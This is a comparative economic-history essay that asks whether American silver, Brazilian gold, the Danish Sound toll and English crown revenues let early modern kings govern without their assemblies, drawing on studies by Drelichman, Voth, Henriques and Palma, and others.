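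Drelichman argues instead that the Genoese were too united for Philip to default whenever it suited him, and that he stopped paying only when he had run out of money. On this account, a shortage of silver brought on the crisis and a record fleet in 1577 helped to end it, whereas for Chamley and Álvarez-Nogal the binding limit on the king was a tax that the cities controlled. On either account, Philip needed more than silver to settle with his bankers. Chamley and Álvarez-Nogal's dates imply that the Cortes held out for two years while the economy seized up.

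The doubled tax then let the king issue new juros. Lending resumed in 1578, and within ten years he had built the Armada.

### Conditions on the millones

After the defeat of the Armada in 1588, Philip went back to the Cortes for an excise to rebuild his fleet. It was called the *millones*, after the eight million ducats it was supposed to raise over six years. This time the representatives attached conditions. The cities would collect and administer the money, and they would hand it over only if a commission dominated by city representatives found that the king had kept the terms of the previous agreement. Drelichman describes this as the first time an assembly in a large European state gained control over spending.

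The Cortes won their best terms in 1591, just after silver's share of revenue had peaked. If independent revenue simply replaced consent, they should have done worst then. The bargaining theory can explain this, because Philip's spending had grown faster than his silver, so he needed more from the cities. The reason they did so much better than in the 1570s, when Philip had also spent the money before raising it, is less clear. Perhaps after the Armada he had more to lose from a refusal than the Cortes did.

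The next Cortes opened in May 1592 and sat for the rest of the reign. In *Oposición política y juicio del gobierno en las Cortes de 1592-98*, Thompson (1997) studied how the representatives voted and found an organised opposition with a coherent political programme.

The conditions were hard to enforce. Drelichman and Voth draw on the historian Charles Jago's account of the Cortes' struggle with the Habsburg kings over the millones. The commission kept looking for ways to control the money but never managed to stop the king from spending it on other things. The crown gradually filled the commission with its own men, within a decade according to Drelichman's survey and from the 1620s according to the 2008 chapter. In 1647, as Philip IV declared another bankruptcy, the Council of Finance absorbed the commission, leaving royal officials to supervise the crown's spending.

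Silver does not directly explain that last step, since silver revenue had been falling since early in the century. The Cortes could punish the king for breaking the agreement only by refusing the next renewal, and by then the crown could hardly have kept an army in the field without the renewals.

### Counting the years

Henriques and Palma counted the years in which the assemblies of Castile and England met. They counted years rather than sessions because a parliament that meets for months and refuses to agree checks a king more than one that votes a tax in a week. They left out meetings that kings summoned but that historians cannot confirm took place. The last two columns of the table give the number of years in which the Castilian Cortes decided on an extraordinary tax and the median size of those taxes.

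| Period | Castile, years with a meeting | England, years with a meeting | Castile, years with a decision on an extraordinary tax | Castile, median extraordinary tax as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–49 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 1550–99 | 35 | 21 | 17 | 0.2 |
| 1600–49 | 38 | 24 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 1650–99 | 11 | 29 | 2 | 1.2 |

The Cortes met in 73 of the hundred years from 1550 to 1649, a period that covers the whole silver boom and the beginning of its decline. They met much less after 1650, when silver could no longer have made the king independent of them. Extraordinary taxes grew heavier as silver declined, so the kings did turn to their subjects for money, but after 1650 they did so mostly without the Cortes.

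The number of meetings is an imperfect measure of an assembly's power. Only the king could summon the assembly, and he might do so often because it always agreed to his requests. The constitutional historian William Stubbs wrote that English shires and boroughs regarded frequent parliaments as another name for frequent taxation. A king might also avoid an assembly that had refused him. Henriques and Palma suggest this as one reason why Portugal's Cortes met in only four years between 1550 and 1599. The number of meetings alone therefore cannot show whether Philip II kept the Cortes sitting because they were strong or because they were useful to him.

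Henriques and Palma also compared how often the assemblies refused or reduced taxes. English parliaments did not refuse any tax the king requested between 1385 and 1600, while the Castilian Cortes refused 2.4 percent. The Cortes obtained reductions in 14 percent of the taxes it approved between 1385 and 1700, compared with 3 percent in England, though the English reductions were larger. Ten of the thirteen Castilian reductions came before 1451. The other three, in 1544, 1596 and 1624, are too few to show a trend in the silver period, though one came close to the period's peak.

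The Cortes had the most success with their petitions in 1575–99, the quarter century when the king had the most silver. In 1547–74 the Castilian crown granted 15 percent of the laws they proposed, while 24 percent of the English Parliament's bills succeeded. In 1575–99 Castile's rate rose to 33 percent and England's fell to 17 percent. Castile's rate then dropped to 8 percent in 1600–24, and the Cortes sent the king their last list of general petitions in 1617. After that they could still attach demands to each new tax, and they attached dozens.

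One weakness in these figures works against Henriques and Palma's own case. They treat the sales tax as permanent from 1390, so they leave out the quarrel of the 1570s, when the Cortes resisted longest. Their tally of tax decisions also records only the year the two sides agreed, so several years of haggling over one tax would appear as years when the Cortes met about something else.

Henriques and Palma mainly dispute *The Rise of Europe*, a 2005 article in which Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that Atlantic trade made countries rich where kings were already constrained around 1500, as in England and the Netherlands, but did much less for Spain and Portugal, whose monarchies were absolutist from the start. Henriques and Palma object that the article scored royal power by formal rules as described in an encyclopedia of world history, which covers Iberia thinly. When they rescored the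 countries, the results no longer held. They add that Tudor kings debased the English coinage ruinously and seized the Church's lands, whereas sixteenth-century Castilian kings kept the currency stable and borrowed at lower interest rates than private citizens did.

Drelichman and Voth's argument about silver requires that the king of Castile was not yet absolute in 1500, since otherwise there would have been no limits on his power for silver to weaken. Henriques and Palma support that premise, but they date the decline of the Cortes to the middle of the seventeenth century, two or three generations later than the argument would suggest.

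### Nobles outside the assembly

The nobles had left the Cortes before the silver arrived. In 1538 Charles V asked them and the cities to accept a new sales tax on goods such as food and drink. The nobles refused, and after that session the crown no longer summoned them as an estate, which left the cities to bargain alone. Potosí began producing silver only some years later.

The nobles' absence from the Cortes mattered later. Castilian nobles paid sales taxes but not the direct taxes that the Cortes voted. Boucoyannis's argument that people have little reason to defend an assembly through which the king cannot tax them, made about continental assemblies, applies here. When the crown stopped summoning the Cortes in the 1660s, the richest families in Castile had not sat there as a body for more than a century.

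Drelichman (2005), in *All that glitters*, used lawsuits over noble status at the royal court in Valladolid to trace how commoners moved into the nobility. As the empire grew more expensive and mineral income fell, the crown raised taxes but also let capable people escape them by becoming nobles. He thinks this did lasting damage to the economy, because it rewarded talented families for giving up productive work. From the second half of the sixteenth century, the kings also sold royal towns to noble families, who acquired a lord's rights over them. These sales raised money without a vote of the Cortes, but unlike silver, they used up the crown's assets and gave buyers privileges that the king could not easily take back.

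The change may have reached the Cortes too. In a sample of 418 representatives from 1476 to 1515, a minority came from noble families. In the Cortes of 1655, 66 percent held a title or a lordship or belonged to a military order, as did 51 percent in the Cortes of 1660–64. The comparison is rough because the categories differ. Still, many of the men who voted on taxes in the mid-seventeenth century were exempt from the direct ones.

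### Asking the cities one at a time

Philip IV (r. 1621–1665) kept the Cortes in session for nearly 27 years, almost two thirds of his reign, according to Lorenzana de la Puente's *Política y hacienda en 1660-64. Las últimas Cortes de Castilla* (1993). Over the same reign, his ministers found ways to do without them. From 1632 the cities lost the final say over what their representatives granted. In the 1640s the crown obtained and renewed taxes while no Cortes were sitting. By the 1650s the royal councils were advising against calling the Cortes.

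The king called the Cortes once more in 1660 to pay for the reconquest of Portugal, which had broken away twenty years earlier. He was now poor by Philip II's standards. According to a treasury report of 1663, more than 70 percent of a year's income was already committed to bondholders. He had also suspended payments in 1660 and again in 1662. Under the bargaining theory, a ruler in this position should have to call his assembly and offer it good terms.

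The assembly bargained hard. The crown wanted representatives who could decide without consulting their cities, and the cities resisted so strongly that ten delegates were missing on the opening day. When the king asked for a million ducats in one early proposal, he got 200,000 and accepted six conditions, including a commission for the representatives themselves. The Cortes then granted nothing for seventeen months. Over four years he put 34 proposals to the Cortes, which accepted five outright. He left 85 of its 124 petitions unanswered.

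In 1663 the representatives asked to see the accounts and offered to pay off half of the crown's estimated debts through a permanent 1 percent surcharge on sales if they could oversee the repayment. The king took the surcharge but refused to let them supervise the repayment. Within months they were complaining that he had broken the agreement.

Philip IV closed the session in October 1664 and summoned another for September 1665, but he died, and the ministers who governed for his young son let the summons lapse. From 1667 they renewed the taxes by writing to each city council separately. Lorenzana de la Puente points out that a new Cortes would have asked what had happened to the surcharge, and that most of the recent grants were due to expire with the Portuguese war. The crown therefore had good reason not to call one.

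I. A. A. Thompson has argued in several essays that the cities shared responsibility for the end of the Cortes. Lorenzana de la Puente largely agrees, though he finds it hard to believe that town councils campaigned against their own parliament for so long. He thinks they did not destroy the Cortes but also did not fight to restore it. Under Philip IV, the local oligarchies had secured a tax system that suited them because they ran the collection. In 1660, a Seville councillor arguing against giving the city's delegates full powers remarked that cities had often granted in their own council chambers what their representatives had refused in the Cortes.

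Cities were also easier to pressure one at a time. A royal official, the *corregidor*, presided over each city council. In 1660 the corregidor of Salamanca spent nearly a month calling council meetings and dissolving them whenever he seemed likely to lose the vote, until his supporters had grown from four to a majority of the nearly forty councillors. The corregidor of Soria waited to hold the vote until four opponents were away. This resembles the divide-and-rule strategy that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled, except that the crown had little money for bribes and used local privileges and procedure instead.

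The king therefore still needed consent after 1664, and he still got it from city oligarchs. But they no longer met in one assembly, where they could compare his promises and refuse him together. The lack of an assembly also hurt the crown's credit. Henriques and Palma connect the crown's inability to sell new juros from the 1660s with the end of the taxes, voted by the Cortes, that had backed these bonds. For more than a century afterwards it could not borrow long-term. It had turned instead to forced loans, forced sales of bonds and a debased coinage.

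### Which version of the claim survives

Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos (2022) make the strong version of the claim in *American treasure and the decline of Spain*, writing that parliaments stopped meeting around the middle of the seventeenth century because extra revenue had freed the crown from negotiating taxes. They do not test this, and the timing is evidence against it. Philip II negotiated almost without pause in the years when silver was most abundant, and the crown was bankrupt by the time his grandson stopped needing the Cortes.

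They do test the effect on the economy, by comparing Spain with an artificial Spain, a weighted mix of England, France, Italy and Sweden that had followed Spain's path through the fifteenth century. By 1600 income per head was close to 40 percent higher in the real Spain. By 1750 it was 40 percent lower, after prices had risen by up to 200 percent more than in the artificial Spain and Spanish exports had lost their markets. England makes up 73 percent of the mix for income per head, so part of the later gap must reflect England's own growth after 1650.

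Even so, their evidence suggests that silver could have weakened the Cortes more slowly, by impoverishing the towns represented there. Burgos, the senior city in the assembly and a centre of the wool trade, shrank from 20,000 inhabitants in 1575 to 3,000 in 1646. Merchants who lost their trade had less money to offer the king, which would have reduced their towns' bargaining power. Nobody seems to have tested whether the cities that declined most also gave way most easily, and Seville went on resisting although it was hit hard.

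The evidence supports a narrower claim than Drelichman and Voth's. With silver as backing, Philip II could start a war on credit and ask for taxes once the army was in the field, and in the 1570s this got him better terms than asking first would have. He still needed the Cortes, because most of his debt ended up as bonds that their taxes had to service. The historian José Ignacio Fortea concluded that it suited the kings to work with the Cortes rather than against them, according to *El papel de las Cortes*, a review of his work in Revista de Libros. But the debts outlasted the silver and left Philip IV so desperate for money that his ministers looked for a way to raise it without a debate.

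Silver probably played no larger part than that in the end of the Cortes. France had no silver source like Potosí, yet its Estates General did not meet between 1615 and 1789.

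## Did gold and shipping tolls free the kings of Portugal and Denmark?

The Cortes of Portugal met for the last time before the nineteenth century in 1697–98, just as gold began to arrive from Brazil. This timing seems to support the theory that independent income lets rulers govern without the consent of elites and parliaments, whereas the timing in Castile counts against it. But the Portuguese evidence is weaker than the dates suggest, because the crown was taxing its subjects without the Cortes before it had much gold. Denmark provides better evidence, although its kings charged a toll on foreign shipping for more than two centuries while a council of nobles kept the right to refuse them wars and taxes. Christian IV used his own money to fight a war that the council opposed, and the council recovered its influence once he had lost the war and the money.

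### Gold from Brazil

Adventurers looking for silver and for people to enslave found gold around 1694 in what is now the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. They tried to keep it secret, but the news had spread by 1697, and by 1705 as many as 50,000 prospectors and enslaved people may have lived in the mining towns. As in Spanish America, private people ran the mines and the king claimed a fifth. The mines produced about 40,000 kilograms in each of the first two decades of the eighteenth century, 100,000 in the 1720s and more than 140,000 in the 1730s.

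The Portuguese Cortes, which still included clergy and nobles as well as towns, met in seven years between 1650 and 1699 and then not again until 1828. In *The Cross of Gold*, Kedrosky and Palma (2021) argue that the Cortes stopped meeting because gold freed the king from having to negotiate with his subjects. Gold gave the crown extra revenue and helped bring about the Methuen Treaty of December 1703, which gave Portugal English military protection. In the bargaining example, gold raised the king's existing income and the alliance reduced the amount he needed to spend.

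To measure the economic effect, Kedrosky and Palma compare Portugal with a mix of other European countries, as Charotti and colleagues did for Spain. By 1800 income per head was more than 40 percent lower in Portugal than in the mix. The comparison covers only prices and income. Their argument about the end of the Cortes relies on the order of events. A similar comparison for assemblies would be hard to make because the countries available for the mix include Spain and France, whose assemblies had lapsed before the gold arrived.

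### What the king received

In *Production, Supply and Circulation of 'National' Gold Coins in Brazil (1720-1807)*, Lima and Sousa (2015) report that 557 tonnes of gold, worth 271,000 contos (a conto was a million réis), reached Lisbon in those years. Private owners received 78 percent of it. The other 22 percent was the state's net tax revenue, which came to almost 60,000 contos, or about 680 a year.

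The legal historian António Manuel Hespanha gives figures in *As Finanças Portuguesas nos Séculos XVII e XVIII* that help to show how large this was. Some are in cruzados, converted here at 400 réis each.

| Income or request | Contos |
|---|---|
| Sales tax, each year from the mid-sixteenth century for about 150 years | 200 |
| Sum the king asked for at the Cortes of 1698 | 240 |
| Tobacco monopoly around 1698, by one contemporary estimate | 640 |
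| Royal gold reaching Lisbon, yearly average for 1720–1807 | 680 |

An average year's gold was worth nearly three times what the king had asked of the last Cortes. But the tobacco monopoly, which he also controlled, was bringing in almost as much before the gold arrived. In 1674 the king had offered 500,000 cruzados of his own towards the needs of the realm, to be paid from the tobacco revenue.

The king's gold revenue could have replaced the taxes that the Cortes usually granted in the later seventeenth century, but not those of a major war. Kedrosky and Palma put gold imports at about 5 percent of Portugal's GDP until 1770, with peaks of around 7 percent. If the king's share was 22 percent throughout, he received between 1.1 and 1.5 percent of GDP. According to Henriques and Palma, the median extraordinary tax that the Cortes granted was 0.4 percent of GDP in 1651–1700, and 2.4 percent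 in the previous half-century, when Portugal began its war of independence from Spain.

The king also gained from privately owned gold, because its owners spent much of it on imports, on which he collected customs duties. Portugal imported English goods worth £1.3 million a year in 1756–60, at least 70 percent of them woollens, and the treaties allowed a duty of 23 percent on English textiles. If officials had collected that duty on the full value of the woollens, it would have brought in more than £200,000 a year, roughly as much as the royal gold.

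### Taxing without the Cortes

This was enough for a king to live on in peacetime without asking for grants, but Portuguese kings kept taxing their subjects. Hespanha writes that, until the early eighteenth century, the general opinion in Portugal was that a tax needed the consent of the Cortes. In May 1704, five months after the Methuen Treaty, the crown revived the *décima*, a tax of a tenth on income from land, offices, interest and trade. It replaced the *décima* with a levy of 4.5 percent in 1715 and restored it in 1762 for another war with Spain. The Cortes did not meet to approve any of these taxes.

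The treaty had brought Portugal into the War of the Spanish Succession, so at first it increased the king's need for money. The mines then produced less than a third of what they would in the 1730s. Under the bargaining theory, the king should therefore have called the Cortes. The expectation of more gold may have helped him to borrow, as silver had helped Philip II, but it does not explain why people paid a tax without a vote in the Cortes. A simpler explanation is that the Cortes had granted the décima during the war of independence, and reviving an old tax was easier than introducing a new one.

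The Cortes had also become rare long before the gold arrived. They met in 18 of the 50 years from 1450 to 1499, but in only 13 of the 150 years from 1500 to 1649. The steepest fall came just after 1500, when the crown was acquiring monopolies of pepper and brazilwood from its new conquests. That timing fits the theory better than the timing of the gold. But the Cortes had refused taxes in 1459 and 1477, which may have discouraged later kings from calling them.

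Still, the Cortes kept some influence in the later seventeenth century. In 1674 they reduced a tax that the crown had requested. Towns in the empire gained the right to take part: Goa in 1645, Salvador in Brazil in 1653 and São Luís do Maranhão in 1676. The gold could therefore have ended an institution that might otherwise have recovered, as Kedrosky and Palma believe it did.

But money was seldom the official reason for a meeting of the Cortes. Henriques and Palma found that, of the seven years in which it met between 1650 and 1699, Portuguese kings called it to request a tax in only one and to settle dynastic questions in four, though the representatives often voted taxes while they were there. João V in 1706, José I in 1750 and Maria I in 1777 all came to the throne without a meeting. Gold revenue does not directly explain why kings stopped asking the Cortes to recognise their heirs.

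### Pombal

João V spent much of the revenue from Brazil on display, including the palace and convent at Mafra and an embassy to the pope. His successor, José I, left government largely to his minister Sebastião José de Carvalho e Melo, later Marquis of Pombal, who in practice ruled Portugal from about 1755 to 1777. Kedrosky and Palma attribute his rule to the lack of checks on the crown. Pombal imprisoned many political opponents, put his brother at the head of the Inquisition, took control of censorship and expelled the Jesuits. Until 1759, about 20,000 pupils attended school below university level, a number Portugal did not reach again until the 1930s.

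Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would expect a ruler with free resources and a small ruling coalition to suppress the press in this way. However, gold output peaked around 1750 and shipments were falling by the early 1770s, so Pombal tightened his control during the decline. In 1761 he also created a single royal treasury that would outlast the gold, with one chief treasurer and double-entry accounts. The Portuguese churchman Manuel Severim de Faria had proposed this reform in 1624. *Pombal y el Imperio Atlántico*, a study of the treasury's political effects, describes how the king and his leading ministers gradually took over more decisions.

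Powerful groups could still win concessions. Pombal's rules of 1762 made the clergy pay the décima, but in 1777, the year he fell, the crown exempted them again. It did not tax them again until 1796, when it also revived a heavier tax, first levied in the 1650s, on people who held crown property by royal grant. The following year it brought back stamped paper, which Portugal had abandoned in the 1660s. The bargaining theory predicts that a king whose gold is running out will call his assembly again, but the Portuguese crown taxed nobles and clergy without doing so.

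One reason may be that people paid little. José Bacelar Chichorro, an official writing in 1795, reckoned that the Portuguese paid the crown about a tenth as much per head as the Dutch or the English. Gold, customs and tobacco probably helped keep taxes low, and people who paid so little had less reason to demand a say. Hespanha also warns against taking "absolute" literally, since custom and ideas of just government limited what kings could do with their finances even when no assembly was sitting.

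### Assemblies that lapsed without treasure

Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker counted the meetings of assemblies across Europe from the twelfth century to 1789. They found that assemblies declined over most of southern and central Europe in the early modern period and grew stronger in England and the Netherlands. Henriques and Palma have corrected parts of the count, which included some doubtful Portuguese and Castilian meetings and used a simple average of five different parliaments for Spain. The corrections change the timing of the Iberian assemblies' decline, but the count still shows a decline.

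France is the most useful comparison for Portugal, because its Estates General stopped meeting after 1615 even though its kings had no American treasure. Henriques and Palma suggest that earlier French kings had avoided the assembly because it was hard to manage. In the sixteenth century Francis I had claimed that he could take from his subjects all that he needed, "according to my will". His successors levied direct taxes on their own authority, sold offices and bargained with the assemblies that survived in some provinces. Louis XVI recalled the Estates General in 1789, when he was close to bankruptcy, as the theory would predict, but his predecessors had often been short of money without recalling it.

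A Portuguese king without gold might therefore have stopped calling the Cortes anyway. The evidence supports at most the claim that gold made it easier for kings to manage without the Cortes in peacetime, when the sums involved were small. Kedrosky and Palma themselves say that a windfall's political effects depend on a country's existing institutions, and the Portuguese Cortes had met in only about one year in ten since 1500.

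### The toll at Elsinore

Ships sailing between the North Sea and the Baltic usually passed through the Sound, the narrow strait between Denmark and what is now southern Sweden. Until the mid-seventeenth century the Danish king held both shores. Merchants had to stop at Helsingør (Elsinore) and pay him a toll. Danish kings levied it from 1429 to 1857, according to *The Sound Toll at Elsinore*, a history of its collection. The king had to keep an expensive fleet to enforce it.

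The toll supplied two thirds of the Danish treasury's income at its peak in the sixteenth century, according to Tontine Coffee House's *The Sound Toll* (2019), a post on a financial history blog. The kings' other main source of income was land. When Denmark became Lutheran in the 1530s, the crown took over the Church's estates and then owned half the country's land. Aarhus University's *The Crown and the nobility* explains that these two sources paid for the court and the navy in peacetime. The crown levied extra taxes for a war with Sweden in 1563–70, paid off the debt, and then dropped the taxes.

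For the first 230 years of the toll, Danish kings had to deal with the Council of the Realm, a body of about twenty nobles that elected the king. Before his coronation, the king signed a charter requiring the Council's consent to new taxes, important laws and war. He chose its members, but in practice from the richest and most influential families, and they usually served for life. He also had to appoint Danish nobles to run the districts from which his land revenue came. Tontine Coffee House's claim that the toll let kings rule without parliamentary interference until the middle of the nineteenth century is therefore wrong for this period.

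The Council therefore had rights that did not depend on the king's need for money. It could refuse a war even if he could pay for it. But it met only once or twice a year, so it mostly reacted to the king's plans, and it had little influence over Schleswig and Holstein, the duchies to the south that the king ruled as duke.

### War as Duke of Holstein

Christian IV inherited the throne in 1588 as a boy and took over the government in 1596. Jørgen Hein describes his quarrels with the Council in *The "Danish War" and Denmark's Further Role in the Conflict*. The king wanted a war with Sweden and a standing army of hired soldiers. The Council preferred peace and a small, cheaper national militia, but both supported a strong fleet to protect the toll.

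For years the Council put off Christian's requests for war with Sweden. It began to give way when a Swedish blockade of Baltic ports threatened the fleet's supply of timber and hemp. In 1611 Christian forced a decision by announcing that he would fight Sweden as Duke of Holstein if he could not do so as King of Denmark. Sweden was unlikely to spare the kingdom just because its king was fighting under another title. If the Council refused, it might still get a war and would have no say in how Christian fought it, so it agreed.

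Independent revenue must have made Christian's threat more believable, because he could begin to pay an army without a Danish tax. But money alone would not have been enough, because he also needed a second title that the Council did not control. Philip II had no such option in Castile, although he could borrow.

Denmark fared better in the war and obtained a favourable peace in 1613. Sweden paid more than a million thalers in four instalments between 1616 and 1619, while Denmark held the fortress of Elfsborg as security. By about 1620 this indemnity, the toll and a balanced budget had made Christian one of the richest rulers in Europe. He lent money to foreign princes and to Danish nobles, so some members of the class that was supposed to check him owed him money. He also built fortresses, founded trading companies and created an army of 4,000 peasant soldiers.

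Christian's conflict with the Council grew as he became richer. When war broke out in Germany in 1618, the Council temporarily approved some troops, and Christian used them to make Hamburg accept his plans to win north German bishoprics for his sons. By the early 1620s these foreign ventures were costing more than he earned. In early 1625 he nevertheless had himself elected military commander of the Lower Saxon Circle, a league of north German territories, and entered the Thirty Years' War against the Council's will, as Duke of Holstein.

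Christian raised about 20,000 men. The English and Dutch subsidies he had hoped for did not arrive, and in August 1626 the Catholic general Tilly defeated him at Lutter. The next year the imperial army occupied and plundered Jutland, the Danish mainland. The Council had voted against the war, but its members' tenants and estates suffered from it. In 1629 the emperor returned the conquered land on condition that Christian stayed out of German affairs.

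This is the clearest case so far in which a ruler's own income let him act against the wishes of the people who had a right to refuse him. Like Philip II, Christian had fought first and asked for money afterwards, but with a worse result. Philip's subjects feared what an unpaid army might do in the Netherlands. Christian had lost his war and much of his credibility, and he now needed money to defend a border that had already failed once.

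### The Council recovers

After the German war the crown collected taxes every year instead of only in emergencies, and each tax needed the Council's agreement. The councillors disliked these taxes because peasants who paid more tax had less left for rent. They won exemptions for some of their own peasants, accepted several increases and, according to Hein, kept control of the money. This led to two separate administrations, one royal and one noble, which made it hard to spend the money well.

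In 1638 Christian tried to get round the Council by summoning all adult noblemen, with representatives of the towns and the clergy, to a meeting of the estates. He hoped they would be easier to persuade. They granted new taxes but gave the money to a new group of noble commissioners.

That left the toll, which he could increase by himself. Between 1639 and 1642 he tripled it. The Dutch, whose ships dominated the Baltic trade, responded by backing Sweden, and in 1644 a combined Swedish and Dutch force destroyed the Danish fleet. Denmark gave up the islands of Gotland and Ösel the following year. The toll did not depend on Danish taxpayers, but foreign powers could fight back against it. High rates may also have reduced what the toll earned later. *Trade and Taxation*, a master's thesis by Meincke and Smith (2025), analysed the toll registers and concluded that they probably did. This evidence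 is weak because the registers do not give the value of cargoes, so the thesis had to use the number of ships as a stand-in for the tax rate.

When Christian died in 1648, his government was bankrupt, and his eldest son, the chosen successor, had died shortly before him. This let the Council make the next king, Frederik III, sign a charter that increased its control. Over Christian's long reign, the Council had lost influence when he was rich and gained it when he was poor, while the constitutional rules stayed much the same. This fits the bargaining theory well.

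At the 1648 meeting of the estates, nobles outside the Council asked for such meetings to take over much of the Council's power over taxes and laws. The Aarhus historians think this could have led to a permanent parliament like England's. The Council refused in order to protect its standing, so it had few allies when the next crisis came.

### Absolutism in a bankrupt kingdom

Frederik III of Denmark called the estates to Copenhagen in the autumn of 1660 to ask for money, and by December he was an absolute monarch. Under a simple version of the theory, he should have been at the mercy of his nobles. Denmark had just lost large provinces in a disastrous war with Sweden, and much of the rest of the country was impoverished. The government was deep in debt and could not pay for the army it thought it needed.

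The estates could not agree on who should pay. The nobles proposed a tax that would fall on traders, while the townsmen and clergy wanted to cut the nobles' tax exemptions and their profits from running the royal districts. The townsmen also asked for more power for the estates, but the Council again refused. The townsmen and clergy then proposed making the crown hereditary, which would end the elections that let the Council impose conditions on each new king. The nobles gave way on taxes, but too late to save their position.

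Frederik could force the nobles to give in because he controlled an army of mercenaries, mostly under foreign officers, that the crown had raised after 1658. On 10 October he declared a state of emergency in Copenhagen and shut the nobles inside the city. Three days later they surrendered, and on 17 October the estates annulled his charter. A committee was supposed to write a new constitution, but it left the task to the king, who dissolved the estates in December.

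The divide-and-rule theory of Acemoglu and colleagues partly fits this case, since the king won by siding with one group against another. But he did not buy the townsmen's support with toll money. They wanted the nobles to lose their privileges, and he could offer that without paying anything. Lack of money may even have made him act sooner, because the estates had agreed only on cutting the army, and he could not have held the city with fewer troops.

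Frederik's victory depended on an army he could barely afford and on townsmen who resented the nobles more than they feared the king. The toll may have mattered more to his successors. It went straight to the king until 1816, which would have made it easier for them to rule without calling the estates again.

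## Why did English kings with their own income end up tied to Parliament?

English kings had as many chances as Danish kings to rule without their assembly. Between the 1530s and 1688 they took over the monasteries, charged customs duties that Parliament had not voted, accepted money from the king of France and collected taxes that Parliament had granted for life. Three of them governed for years without calling a Parliament. But none had enough money for a long war, and James II, who had the best income, lost his throne when his own supporters turned against him. Parliament then stopped granting kings most of their revenue for life, and after that kings could not govern for long without calling Parliament.

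### Henry VIII and the monasteries

Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their property. Parliament passed the statutes that allowed this, but once the land was his, he could spend the rents without its approval. In the 1540s he sold much of the land, mostly to nobles and gentry of the kind who sat in Parliament, to pay for wars against Scotland and France.

The sales did not spare Henry's subjects from taxes either. Henriques and Palma put the median extraordinary tax that Parliament granted between 1501 and 1550 at 1.3 percent of GDP, more than in either of the next two half-centuries and far above the Castilian figure. From 1542 the crown also debased the coinage, which an English king could do on his own authority. By 1555 it had cut the precious metal in a penny by 83 percent, and prices had risen by 123 percent. Henry still needed Parliament because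 his wars cost more than his huge windfall brought in.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989), an article on seventeenth-century England, reports that Elizabeth I raised £750,000 for her war with Spain by selling a quarter of the crown's land. James I, the first Stuart king, succeeded her in 1603 and sold another quarter, and his son Charles I sold the rest. At the price Elizabeth got, the whole estate would have sold for about £3 million, or six years of royal spending at the 1617 level.

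### What James I could raise

In 1617 James I spent £486,000 and took in £450,000, according to figures that North and Weingast take from David Hume's eighteenth-century history. Only £80,000 came from land. Customs brought in £190,000, including "impositions", extra duties the king added on his own authority. Most of the remaining £180,000 came from feudal rights such as wardship, under which the crown managed the estates of underage heirs, often for its own profit.

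James looked for money that did not need Parliament's vote, but most of what he found ran out. In 1611 he created a new hereditary title, baronet, and sold it for £1,095, promising to limit the numbers. The sales had raised £90,000 by 1614. He then broke the promise, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. He also demanded loans under threat. In 1604–05 he borrowed £111,891 for one year, but he still owed more than £20,000 of it at the end of 1609, and each broken promise made the next loan harder to get.

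Parliament offered grants if the king would stop creating monopolies and respect property, but James usually preferred to dismiss it. North and Weingast point out that Parliament's refusals made the problem worse, since a king without a grant tried harder to take other people's money.

### Charles I and ship money

Charles I became king in 1625 and was soon at war with both Spain and France. He demanded another forced loan in 1626, and his officials jailed leading refusers or conscripted them to serve abroad. In 1628 Parliament made him accept the Petition of Right, which declared that he could not levy taxes or loans without its consent. He quarrelled with Parliament again the next year, dissolved it and did not call another for eleven years.

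Charles I could rule without Parliament partly because he made peace and so needed less money. He also raised more by collecting customs that Parliament had never granted him, and in the 1630s higher impositions brought him close to solvency.

Charles's most notorious device was ship money. By custom, a king could order coastal towns to provide ships, or money instead, when an enemy threatened at sea. Charles did so in 1634, in peacetime. The next year he extended the demand to inland counties, and he repeated it annually. He relied on the medieval doctrine of necessity but left out the step in which others agreed that the danger was real. John Hampden, a landowner and former member of Parliament, refused to pay. In 1638 the judges narrowly ruled for the king, who could dismiss them and whose family had already dismissed two chief justices.

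For several years sheriffs collected most of the ship money Charles demanded, so it was a substantial income while the country was quiet. But the sheriffs relied on local gentlemen and constables to assess and collect it, as medieval kings had. When Charles tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland, the Scots rebelled, and he needed an army just as English taxpayers stopped paying.

Charles called Parliament in April 1640 and dissolved it within weeks, because its members wanted him to deal with their complaints before they voted any money. That year he seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, which bankrupted many of them. The Scots then occupied the north of England, and he had to promise to pay their army until the two sides reached a settlement. He could keep that promise only by calling Parliament again in November.

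Charles I could not dissolve the Long Parliament in 1640 as he had dissolved earlier ones, because an unpaid Scottish army might have marched south. Philip II of Spain had been able to spend first and ask for money afterwards, but many members of this Parliament feared the king more than they feared the Scots. In 1641 they abolished Star Chamber, a royal court that could overrule ordinary judges, passed a law requiring regular Parliaments, and declared ship money illegal.

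Civil war broke out in 1642. Parliament won and had the king executed in 1649. North and Weingast think the king's opponents would probably have failed if he had commanded a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. The Danish case supports this view, since Frederik III was just as short of money in 1660 but had mercenaries in his capital.

### Charles II and French money

Parliament restored the monarchy in 1660 under Charles II, and the settlement replaced the old feudal revenues with taxes. From then on, every tax legally came from Parliament (Cox 2012, *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*). The Commons tried to estimate the cost of ordinary government and granted enough to cover it for the whole reign, according to British History Online's *Introduction, Part 1*. A grant for life was not fully independent revenue, because Parliament had to approve it once,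 but the king could then collect the money until he died without asking again.

Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. That could cover a careful king's spending in peacetime, but Charles II wanted more. In 1670 he made a secret treaty with Louis XIV of France, who promised him subsidies in return for help against the Dutch.

When the war began in 1672, Charles had already stopped repaying the bankers who had lent to him on his own authority, though he still honoured loans that Parliament had authorised. Within a year he had to ask Parliament for money, and to get it he withdrew a declaration that had eased the laws against Catholics and accepted a new law barring them from office. He made peace in 1674 because Louis's subsidies, which had helped him enter the war, were too small to keep him in it, and he had no prospect of another grant from Parliament.

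Louis later paid Charles to keep Parliament from meeting, because Louis feared that it would push England into a war against France. Charles did not call Parliament again between 1681 and his death in 1685. The French money suited a king who wanted to avoid Parliament, but he could not have used it to fight France, and Louis could have stopped it at any time.

### James II's revenue for life

Parliament was generous to Charles's brother James II. In 1685 it granted him most of his revenue for life, plus additional duties on wine, vinegar, tobacco and sugar for eight years and on linen and silk for five. His income came to about £1.9 million a year, a quarter more than Charles's average, and his customs revenue rose as trade grew.

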